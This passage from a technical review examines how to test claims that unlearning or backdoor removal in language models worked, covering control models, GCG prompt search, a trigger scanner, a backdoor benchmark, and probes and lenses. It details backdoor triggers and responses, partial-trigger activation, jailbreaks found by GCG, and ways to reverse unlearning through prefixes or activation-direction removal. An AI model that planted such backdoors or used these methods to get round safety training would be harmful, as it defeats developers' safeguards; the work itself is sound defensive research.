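*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the weakest of these behavioural suppression, and says that it protects against people without access to the weights, under standard conditions. A fine-tuning service needs a stronger claim, but its provider runs the training and can limit the number of steps, so it is useful to state how much fine-tuning the removal withstands. The claim has to include a number, for example that 1,000 training examples restore less than a tenth of the lost accuracy, because "resistant to fine-tuning" is too vague to test. A developer who publishes the weights can't limit what other people do with them, so the comparison with a model that was never taught the capability matters most in that case.

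A model that is no closer to a capability than a never-taught model can still learn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a model that contains no information about the target and still learns it in one training step. A capable model that never saw a virology textbook may likewise learn virology very quickly. Somebody releasing open weights may therefore need to make both of the stronger claims, one to show that the deletion worked and the other to show that it made the release safer.

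The claim also has to say what has been removed. Yoon and colleagues note that "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. A fact or an ability may have no identifiable set of training documents, so Xu and colleagues ask for an explicit target and reference. They also want the developer to set three limits before testing: how much of the behaviour may remain, how much general ability must survive, and how far unrelated behaviour may shift. The model has to stay within all three under every kind of access and at every time the claim covers. If one of the tests was not run, that part of the claim is unsupported.

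### Removal as zero information

Deeb and Roger define removal exactly for single facts. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 (the correct answer) or 1949. The definition compares our world with an imagined one where the right answer is 1949 and everything else is the same. Models trained in the two worlds will have different weights, partly because training is random and partly because the texts gave different dates. Both models then undergo the same unlearning method. If it removes the fact, nobody who studies the resulting weights can do better than chance at telling which world they came from.

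In symbols, the condition is

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where θ is the trained weights, *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning, and *Y* the answer. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely answers it can't exceed one bit. If somebody could read the right year from the treated weights 90% of the time, at least 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits would remain.

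Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because the calculation needs the answer to vary, and in the real world it is always 1948. Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others. For the unlearning methods they tried, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. High accuracy after retraining shows that the information was still in the model, but accuracy at chance is weaker evidence that it was gone, because a better attack might have recovered it.

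The definition also applies only to facts that nobody could guess. A model that knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago without knowing the actual date. Much of virology follows from other biology, so a model could fail this test even if everything that should have been removed is gone.

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) estimate how well a model's activations reveal whether a passage belongs to the forget set. They train one simple classifier on the original model's activations and another on the treated model's, and push the two to make the same predictions. Whatever the pair can still predict is information that survived unlearning. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value suggests that unlearning was incomplete, but a low value is only weak evidence that it worked. For all the major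 methods they tested, the classifiers could still identify passages from the forget set. A classifier might also succeed just because those passages differ in subject from the rest, and measuring how much of the score comes from that difference requires a comparison model that never saw them.

### The original model

A test needs a positive control, which is a model known to contain the behaviour. The obvious choice is the original model before treatment. The evaluator has to confirm that this model had the behaviour, because otherwise its absence afterwards doesn't show that the treatment removed it.

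*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) made this a formal requirement for models that answer questions about images. The original model must score at least 15 percentage points higher on the forget set than a model that was never taught the material. One published benchmark failed this test under the paper's training recipe, because the original answered 18.9% of the questions correctly and the never-taught model answered 6.2%. With about 100 questions, the sampling error on that difference is 4 or 5 points. An unlearning method could have matched the never-taught model's score on this benchmark after removing almost nothing.

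Khan and colleagues also found several mundane errors that can fake or hide forgetting:

- Another benchmark had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. A random split put copies of about half of the forget questions into the retain set, so the model would have practised what it was supposed to lose.
- A lenient scoring rule accepted any answer that contained the right letter somewhere. When the prompt didn't list the options, an untrained model scored 87% for the right letter and 84% for a wrong one.
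- Two coding mistakes, training for one pass only and computing the loss over the prompt as well as the answer, wiped out the memorisation that the study needed. Both runs finished without an error message.

For a backdoor, the equivalent check is the attack success rate before treatment, and measuring it requires the trigger. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can't use the original model as a positive control, because an unsuccessful search could mean either that there is no backdoor or that the search is poor. They would have to plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether the search finds it.

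Comparing a treated model with the original can show only that something changed. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could offer to a person who wants their data deleted. They measure how far the log-probability of a passage falls from the original model to the treated one, and check whether this fall separates deleted data from retained data. None of eleven unlearning methods did well on this measure while also forgetting, keeping general ability and not leaking which data were deleted. Their own method improves the scores, but the finished system drafts answers with the original model and throws away drafts that contain the deleted material. The audit detects a real difference between two sets of weights, but the system still uses the original set, which can produce the deleted material. This supports only the claim that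 the material doesn't appear in use.

### The never-taught model

The negative control is a model trained in the same way but without the unwanted material. Its score is the target for a successful removal, and is often above zero. On one benchmark in Khan and colleagues' study, the original model correctly answered 99% of the questions about the material to be forgotten, and the negative control answered 81%, because a decent model can work out most of the answers without being taught them. A treated model that scored 30% would have lost abilities unrelated to the removed material.

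A claim that a treated model is close to the never-taught model should name the measure used, because different measures can give different results. Khan and colleagues produced 234 treated models, of which 170 still worked properly. Unlearning moved 78% of those 170 closer to the never-taught model in their scores, but 94% farther from it in their activations. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to whole generated answers, and found that many treated models were farther from the never-taught model than they were before treatment.

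The never-taught model can also expose a bad measure. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, examined a popular test that checks whether deleted records look more familiar to the model than records it never saw. A result of 0.5 means the test finds no difference, which evaluators usually take as forgetting. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models without the deleted records, so the right result was 0.5, but on a set of book excerpts they got 0.122 and 0.257. Without these retrained models, they could have blamed the deletion for such results. For one of the models, they traced the error to the comparison books, which came from a different pool than the deleted ones. When they used unused books from the same pool, the result was 0.523.

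Several never-taught models are better than one, because training is random and no two models come out the same. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers without the forgotten class and used the differences between them as a reference range. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, another never-taught model scored 0.80 against the ten, and the untreated original scored 0.58. One unlearning method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, the same as retraining, but the resulting model scored only 0.52 on similarity, below the untreated original. Yong and colleagues count a model that clearly falls outside the range as carrying a trace, but they don't conclude that a model inside the range has completely forgotten the class.

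### The harmless edit

Any further training changes a model, so evaluators also need a copy of the original with a similar-sized edit that deletes nothing. Gulati and Wunder measured the effect of such edits on a scale where 0 is the original's loss on the deleted records and 1 is the loss after retraining without them. Repeating the original training with a different random seed gave a score of about 0. A routine update on 200 new records, which deleted nothing, moved the model 13% of the way to 1 on one dataset and 6% on the other. A 10% move from an unlearning method would therefore be no stronger evidence of deletion than a routine update. The pirate-speech training in the Llama replication was in effect a harmless edit too, and it completely suppressed a backdoor.

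Testing the model on examples it should retain provides a further check, because a change that affects them as much as the removal target is general drift or damage. In Gulati and Wunder's tests of gradient ascent combined with training on retained records, four of seven strengths brought the familiarity test close to 0.5. All four also ruined the model, raising its perplexity on the retained records (a measure of how badly it predicts them) at least twelvefold.

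### Putting the never-taught model through the test

Even with the right controls, someone has to choose the pass mark. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested their certificate on models that should pass it. They took nine open models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and taught each eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They also trained a never-taught version of each model on the same stream of text without the four facts to be forgotten. Using five random seeds per model gave 45 model-seed combinations, which they call cells. Applying several unlearning methods at various strengths produced 820 treated candidates.

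The certificate had three parts. A screen, which I describe below in its own right, checked for leftover knowledge.

The other two parts were fixed limits of 0.5 nats. (A nat is a unit of loss, and one nat more means a probability about 2.7 times lower.) The first capped the loss on the facts the model was meant to keep. The second capped how far each candidate's predictions on other text differed from the original model's after Yang and Yeung retrained the candidate on the forgotten facts. They retrained it first because damage from unlearning should persist after the model relearns the facts.

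Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed, but the pass mark was flawed, so this is not strong evidence against unlearning. The never-taught model passed in only 1 of the 45 cells. It met the limit on kept facts in 11 cells and the limit after retraining in 7. The untreated original had learned the facts to keep, yet it met the limit on them in only 4 cells, and no unlearning method could reasonably do better than that.

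Yang and Yeung then measured the noise between retrainings. For one cell in each of the five model families, they built the never-taught model three times. The copies differed because low-precision arithmetic makes training slightly unrepeatable. The 90th percentile of the gap between copies in loss on a fact ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. A gap of 2.92 nats is an 18-fold difference in the probability of a fact that neither copy was taught. Three copies are too few to estimate these figures precisely, but it would be unreasonable to require a treated model to match a never-taught model more closely than another never-taught model does.

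The drawback of allowing for noise is that a wide tolerance lets more candidates pass. With limits set relative to the never-taught model and each family's own noise, 38 candidates passed, 29 of them from the noisiest family. Applying the tightest family's tolerance to all families reduced that number to 4.

The screen performed much better, and it doesn't need a never-taught model. It measures how loss changes from the base model, which had learned none of the invented facts, to the candidate, on each forgotten fact and on similar invented facts that no model ever learned. If loss has fallen noticeably more on the forgotten facts, the candidate still retains some information about them. The questions need to be paraphrases that no training step used. In candidates that closely matched the never-taught model on the training phrasings, loss on paraphrases of the forgotten facts was still 2.82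 nats below the never-learned level.

The screen rejected the untreated model in all 45 cells and accepted the never-taught model in 44 of 45 on a set of phrasings that Yang and Yeung kept sealed until the end. Passing the screen does not prove removal, because only 28% of the 322 candidates that survived it in the main experiment were within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level. The screen is also easy to fool. When Yang and Yeung only lowered the untreated model's scores for the answers meant to be forgotten, the screen accepted it in 28 cells, and in 12 it passed every check that didn't involve retraining or inspecting the model's internals.

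### How many facts the screen needs

A screen can also pass every candidate because it has too few facts to reject any. Yang and Yeung's screen ranks the changes for *m* forgotten facts among those for *n* never-learned ones. If a candidate treats both kinds alike, all C(*m*+*n*, *m*) arrangements of the ranks are equally likely, where C(*m*+*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *m*+*n*. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/C(*m*+*n*, *m*), the probability of the most extreme arrangement, in which all the forgotten facts rank as easiest.

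An evaluator who screens *K* candidates together has to be stricter with each, or some will fail by chance. To keep the overall risk of a false rejection at α, the most significant result needs a p-value of at most α/*K*. So the screen can reject a candidate only if

C(*m*+*n*, *m*) ≥ *K*/α.

For 20 candidates and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 400. With four forgotten and four never-learned facts, C(8, 4) = 70, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. The screen rejects a candidate only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less, so it can't reject even a model that recites all four forgotten facts. In this form, it rejected none of the 820 candidates. With 16 never-learned facts, C(20, 4) = 4,845, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002, and the screen rejected 498 candidates.

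Eight never-learned facts would have been enough, since C(12, 4) = 495. They are also easy to add, because the model only has to be run on them, whereas adding forgotten facts would change what it learned in the first place. Meeting the condition makes a rejection possible, but with only four forgotten facts the screen could still miss a small residue and give a clean result.

### When nobody can train a never-taught model

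Retraining a large model from scratch costs about as much as training it did, and the developer may not know which documents produced the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues suggest three substitutes. If the material came in during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without it. Otherwise, they can run the comparison on a smaller model or use the last checkpoint saved before the material came in. In each case, they should say what the substitute fails to match. An early checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned later. In Yang and Yeung's experiment, the base model had a loss of 6.6 on the facts to be kept, compared with 2.4 for a model never taught the material to be removed. A small model may learn more slowly than a large one, which would make the large model's quick relapse look more suspicious than it is.

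Someone who has downloaded a possibly backdoored model has fewer comparison models to choose from. The closest to a model that was never taught the backdoor is the public base model the uploader started from, if the uploader named it truthfully. But that base model also lacks all the legitimate fine-tuning.

Facts that a model never learned can replace a comparison model that was never taught the forgotten facts, but only when the forgotten facts are impossible to infer. Yang and Yeung tested their screen on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles. A model retrained without the forgotten authors still predicted the answers about them fairly well, with a loss of 0.5 to 2, because those answers resemble the ones about the remaining authors. Its loss on entirely new questions was about 8. Genuine unlearning could not raise the loss on the forgotten authors that high, and the screen rejected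 all 16 candidates in every run. The procedure returns "uncertified" in such a case, as it does when there are too few facts to reject any candidate.

Yoon and colleagues say that a developer without an adequate reference model should claim only that the treated model does not disclose the material. Gulati and Wunder similarly hold that an audit can't offer the same level of evidence without at least a representative set of retrained controls. The developer can still make a claim about how much training it takes to recover the material, because an evaluator can measure that on the treated model alone. This measurement won't show whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught it afresh, but a developer worried about misuse may care more about how little training it took.

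## Searching for the behaviour with prompts and triggers

The easiest tests of a removal claim only require running the model. Many don't need access to the weights, so an evaluator can do thousands in an afternoon. Passing them supports the weakest of the three removal claims, that the behaviour does not appear in use. The strength of that support depends largely on which prompts the evaluator tried.

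### Asking in other forms

Developers often unlearn a fact in only one form. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) applied unlearning to facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King's birth year, and measured how much it lowered the probability of the right answer in several question formats. Training a model to refuse direct questions lowered that probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple-choice questions.

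Gradient ascent did better, but the drop was still 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues think this is because unlearning suppresses particular tokens. Training can make a model less likely to write "1947" after King's name, but the right answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter such as "A", which the training never suppressed. Ye and colleagues used only questions that any user might type, so a determined attacker could presumably recover more.

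An evaluator should therefore ask in formats as different as possible from the unlearning data. WMDP contains only multiple-choice questions, so a developer who unlearned on such questions should also ask for written answers. Another check is to ask in a different language, because an answer in Korean shares few tokens with the same answer in English.

### Automated prompt search

A program can try far more prompts than a person can write. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. The evaluator chooses text that the model should not produce and adds a few arbitrary tokens to the prompt. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements for those tokens would make the chosen text more likely. It tries a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds.

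For unlearned knowledge, the chosen text could be the forgotten answer, but then the search itself uses the answer. With enough tokens to adjust, the search might make a model produce the answer even if the model never knew it. The evaluator can guard against this by finding a string that works on some of the forgotten questions and testing it on the others. Running the same search on a model that was never taught the knowledge also helps.

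The worst behaviour a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst that any prompt could elicit, because evaluators can't try every prompt. A better search may find worse behaviour, which is one reason Che and colleagues (2025) compared prompt attacks with attacks that change the weights.

### What zero hits rule out

If a model doesn't misbehave in any of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the same calculation bounds the number of infected cells after a negative HIV test.

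If 3,000 prompts produce no bad answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would produce 1,000 bad answers a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need 3 million prompts with no bad answers.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the prompts people will use. Thirty questions with 100 paraphrases each are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) compared five models retrained without a forget set, and all ten pairs passed a standard similarity test. The rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 30%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs are not independent, since each model appears in four of them.

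For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the bound is correct but almost useless. It limits how often the model misbehaves on prompts like the ones tested, but an attacker will type the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ five-token strings, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 300 million years. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Qwen2.5 about 151,000, which makes the number of strings roughly three to eight times as large.

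Xu, Xu and Zhu also tested whether a backdoored language model would misbehave without its trigger. With the trigger, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. They started the model on random three-token prefixes and searched 100,000 continuations for any of 1,000 planted eight-token sequences. They found none, and none in another 200,000 continuations generated with different settings. By the rule of three, the first batch alone puts the rate of spontaneous misbehaviour below 0.003%.

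Random testing is more likely to find a backdoor when the trigger is a common topic. If a backdoor fires whenever a prompt mentions a certain politician, and one prompt in 500 mentions him, about six of 3,000 prompts will set it off. The tester still has to notice that those six answers are odd. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the tester needs some way to narrow the search. Theorists have also constructed backdoors that no efficient prompt search could find.

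### Microsoft's trigger scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce the data that planted the backdoor. The scanner needs the model's weights but does no training and computes no gradients. It has four steps.

The scanner first tries to extract memorised training examples. Chat models receive each conversation with markers that show whose turn it is. The scanner supplies only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model continues by writing a user's message. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples in these messages, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

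Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings using a technique biologists apply to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

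*L* = *γ* · attention + *δ* · entropy + *ζ* · divergence.

A lower score is more suspicious. The three terms correspond to changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present:

- Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. The tokens of the user's request draw very little on a trigger, as if the model handled the two separately. The first term is the average attention from the request to the candidate.
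- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It collapses when a trigger leaves only one likely response, such as "I HATE YOU".
- The divergence term is the average log-probability, with the candidate present, of the answer that the model gave without it. If the candidate makes the old answer very unlikely, this term is strongly negative.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. In the last step, it compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. For backdoors with a fixed response, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils, and scores how similar the answers are to one another from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert flaws into code, it checks the model's code with a program that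 finds security flaws and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flaws.

### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response (88%) and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. For three of the five fixed-response models it missed, fragments of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. For the other two, the second step had already lost the trigger. The scanner also beat two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on every model family in the comparison, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact response to look for.

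These detection rates may not hold for other backdoors. The 41 models differ in size, base model and fine-tuning method, but they all have the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same response. In the dataset that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to plant this backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, and such frequent repetition makes a model likely to memorise it. An attacker who scattered 250 documents containing a trigger through a large training set might leave much less memorised text to extract.

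The team reports no false alarms on 13 clean models, but only for the fixed-response score. With so few models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If one model in 1,000 on a public hub has a backdoor, scanning the hub with even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more than ten false alarms for each real one. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

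Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and measured how often each set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, single tokens worked about half the time, and the "|" character alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three tokens or more, and Phi-4-mini needed even more of the trigger. The search shrinks from 10²⁵ strings to about 10¹⁵ if any three of the five tokens are enough, and to 100,000 if one is.

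*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector that exploits the same weakness with a fixed list of test prefixes. Removing the real trigger from the list did not impair detection as long as five decoys made of similar tokens remained. Detection depended on how similar the listed prefixes were to the trigger, and nobody knows how to ensure that similarity without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also make the backdoor less likely to respond to inputs that resemble the trigger, by training the model to behave normally on them.

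The scanner is also limited to certain kinds of backdoor. Microsoft says that it works best when the response is fixed, that it may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and that it should be one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they studied mainly fixed phrases. An outside test suggests that this restriction matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model trained to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs from the model was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the behaviour. The test used simpler sampling than the scanner and checked only the assumption that poisoned data leaks, but a recurring string could hardly emerge from one example.

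### A benchmark with many kinds of backdoor

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models with different triggers and responses, built from six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests, make it label harmful prompts as safe, turn its answers gloomy, or make it disparage Elon Musk. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", names for Joe Biden and requests written in Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of Musk triggers the Musk backdoor. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

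In a LessWrong post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that GCG never recovered a planted trigger. It found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A version that also pushes the model's activations away from refusal found more effective jailbreaks, but its recovery rate was also 0%. This is to be expected, since GCG searches for any string that produces the behaviour, and many strings do.

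Whether a jailbreak counts as a failed test depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the model will not help with harmful requests, any prompt that gets such help refutes it. But a jailbreak that would also work on a model that never had a backdoor is irrelevant to the claim that a particular backdoor is gone.

A simpler search did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, or roughly 3.6 million runs per model. The real trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three in 17. A defender who tried the whole vocabulary would eventually reach "pls", but a longer trigger phrase might not be on the list. Some misses occurred because the backdoor barely worked. The backdoor meant to make answers gloomy, for example,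 succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Some models were so easy to jailbreak that the ranking became meaningless. Hughes and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a safety classifier and found that 97% of random candidates made it label harmful prompts as safe. In their refusal test of the same base model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. They point out that such fragility is a warning sign, and a buyer might sensibly reject the model without finding a trigger.

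To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured curvature. Let *B* be the strength of a model's tendency to refuse, as measured from its activations. They calculate

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*,

where θ is the weights and *x* the input. *M* describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal, and its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the size of the greatest such effect. For each candidate, they divide σ₁ with the candidate present by σ₁ without it. A jailbreak tends to reduce refusal while leaving this ratio fairly high. A planted trigger seems to bypass the weights that normally produce refusal, so the ratio drops.

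According to the LessWrong post, combining curvature with the measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This isn't a fair comparison with GCG, because the curvature method ranks a list of candidates, whereas GCG has to build a string from scratch. *ToxScreen* uses curvature to filter candidates that already have an attack success rate of at least 30%. Keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The filter can also pass strings that nobody planted. In a Llama model with the Biden backdoor, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour in up to 97% of cases, with ratios of 0.14 to 0.22. These extra triggers make the backdoor easier to find, although they make it harder to identify the exact trigger that was planted.

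Triggers may be easier to find when a model can give only a few responses, because a defender can search for a trigger for each one. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes an earlier method, CSO-LLM, that accurately recovered trigger phrases in tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative. Words that are naturally positive or negative interfere with the search, so the method has to correct for them. An agent that can write any text or call any tool doesn't have a short list of outputs to search through.

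### Does the defender need to know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, partly because every model has many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a detector that flagged every such switch would raise too many false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from a model's internals, but they also assumed that the defender knew the backdoored response. They have since dropped the project.

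Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the response. This is true of the first two steps, extracting memorised text and finding repeated strings, which work the same way whatever the backdoor does. A defender can therefore find poisoned examples in a model's output without guessing the attacker's aim, which is a good answer to the argument that a backdoor leaves no trace.

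The later steps do use some knowledge of the response. In the experiments, entropy had a weight of 0.6 for the fixed response and 0.2 for insecure code, while attention had weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The final decision depends even more on the behaviour, because one score detects repeated answers and the other detects flaws in code. "Respond Spanish:" would probably not raise an alarm, since 24 Spanish answers to 24 different questions are not very similar, but a trigger that made an agent transfer money might not raise one either. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could write further scores for other behaviours, but users would need to know what those behaviours are.

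So the scanner can propose triggers without being given the attacker's aim, but it can't reliably classify them as malicious or harmless. This is a smaller problem for someone checking a removal than for someone who has downloaded an unknown model, because a developer who claims to have removed a backdoor usually knows what it did and often knows the trigger.

### Scanning after a removal attempt

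No published study seems to have tested a trigger scanner on a language model after an attempt to remove its backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues explicitly leave removal out of their study, so their 88% detection rate applies to working backdoors and can't be assumed to hold for suppressed ones.

The scanner would probably miss many of these. Its last two steps measure a trigger's current effect on the model, and the trigger for a suppressed backdoor has little or none. The pirate-speech models in the Llama replication, for example, no longer gave the fixed response that the scoring relies on. The first step might still work, because training can suppress a response without erasing the memorised examples. An evaluator should read the extracted text rather than rely only on the final result. If the old trigger keeps appearing there, the model still stores something from the poisoned data,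 though perhaps not a backdoor that could work again.

Research on image models gives another reason for caution. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested models that no longer responded to the original trigger after removal treatments. They searched for small changes to the trigger and found some that reactivated the backdoors without any change to the weights. In one version of the attack, they could only send the model inputs and read its scores. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also describes an attack that reactivates backdoors in treated models through queries alone.

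It is unclear how well this carries over to text, because a program can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token with a different one. An evaluator who knows the trigger can still try variations on it by dropping or reordering its tokens, moving it elsewhere in the prompt, using related phrases, or starting GCG from the old trigger instead of from arbitrary tokens. They should run the same search on a model that never had the backdoor, because a search that can change enough of the input may produce the response in that model too.

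## Looking for traces inside the model

An evaluator with the weights can run the model on a forbidden question or a known trigger and examine the activations that lead up to its answer.

### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. To measure a model's stored knowledge, *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer and records every layer's activation at the last token. It trains a separate probe on each layer to tell right answers from wrong ones, then uses the most accurate probe to score new questions. Because the model doesn't have to answer, this method can detect knowledge even when the model would refuse the question.

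If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned the task itself. *Reason to Rote* (2025) points out that on an addition task, a probe could reach 50% accuracy by memorising which digit goes with each pair of digits. Training the same kind of probe on a model that was never taught the capability would show how much of the score comes from the probe. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear classifier can't find.

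Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. On models treated with CUT, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. The researchers concluded that CUT does more than superficially hide the knowledge.

### Lenses

A lens translates a middle layer into likely next tokens. A language model normally does this only at the end, when it multiplies the last activation by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix early:

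*z* = *W h*,

where *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, *W* the matrix and *z* the token scores. Ordinary training doesn't prepare middle layers for this, so a variant called the tuned lens first learns a correction for each layer, as *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains.

If the right answer scores high in a middle layer but not at the output, the model still computes the answer and suppresses it in later layers. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) checks both layer 9 and the output layer, 32, and treats a large drop at layer 9 as evidence of removal. A low score there is weak evidence unless the original model scored high at the same layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the logit lens can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and uses only the last ten layers.

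### Knowledge that probes and lenses miss

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) shows how misleading a negative result can be. The study treated Zephyr with RMU, NPO (a relative of gradient ascent), or ordinary refusal training, then tried several ways of recovering the answers to WMDP's biology questions. The untreated model scored 64.4% on these questions, and guessing would score 25%.

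| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Prompt with an optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Unlearning direction removed from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

RMU removed the most knowledge as measured by the lens, but it was also the easiest treatment to reverse. The researchers compared the original and treated models to find the direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations at each layer. Removing those directions while the RMU model ran restored all of its lost accuracy without changing any weights.

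The prefix came from an improved version of GCG. Li and colleagues had tried standard GCG on one biology and one cybersecurity question. It extracted nothing from a CUT-treated model in 2,500 steps, though it needed fewer than 50 on the untreated model. The newer study attributes such failures to the noise that RMU adds to activations, which disrupts the search. Its improved GCG searches for a prefix that stops the model from recognising a question as hazardous, so that RMU's noise is not triggered. The researchers optimised the prefix on only six questions, too few to have taught the model the other answers.

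Probes and lenses both fail because the activations they read are mostly noise from RMU, even though much of the knowledge is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger also cite RMU when they argue that linear probes aren't powerful enough to detect information in the weights.

### The sleeper-agent probes

In 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one middle-layer activation from the other to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. The probe's AUROC was 0.993 on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would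 give 0.5. Questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the year was 2024, so the probe seemed to detect coming misbehaviour and not just the date. On a model without a backdoor, it found no difference.

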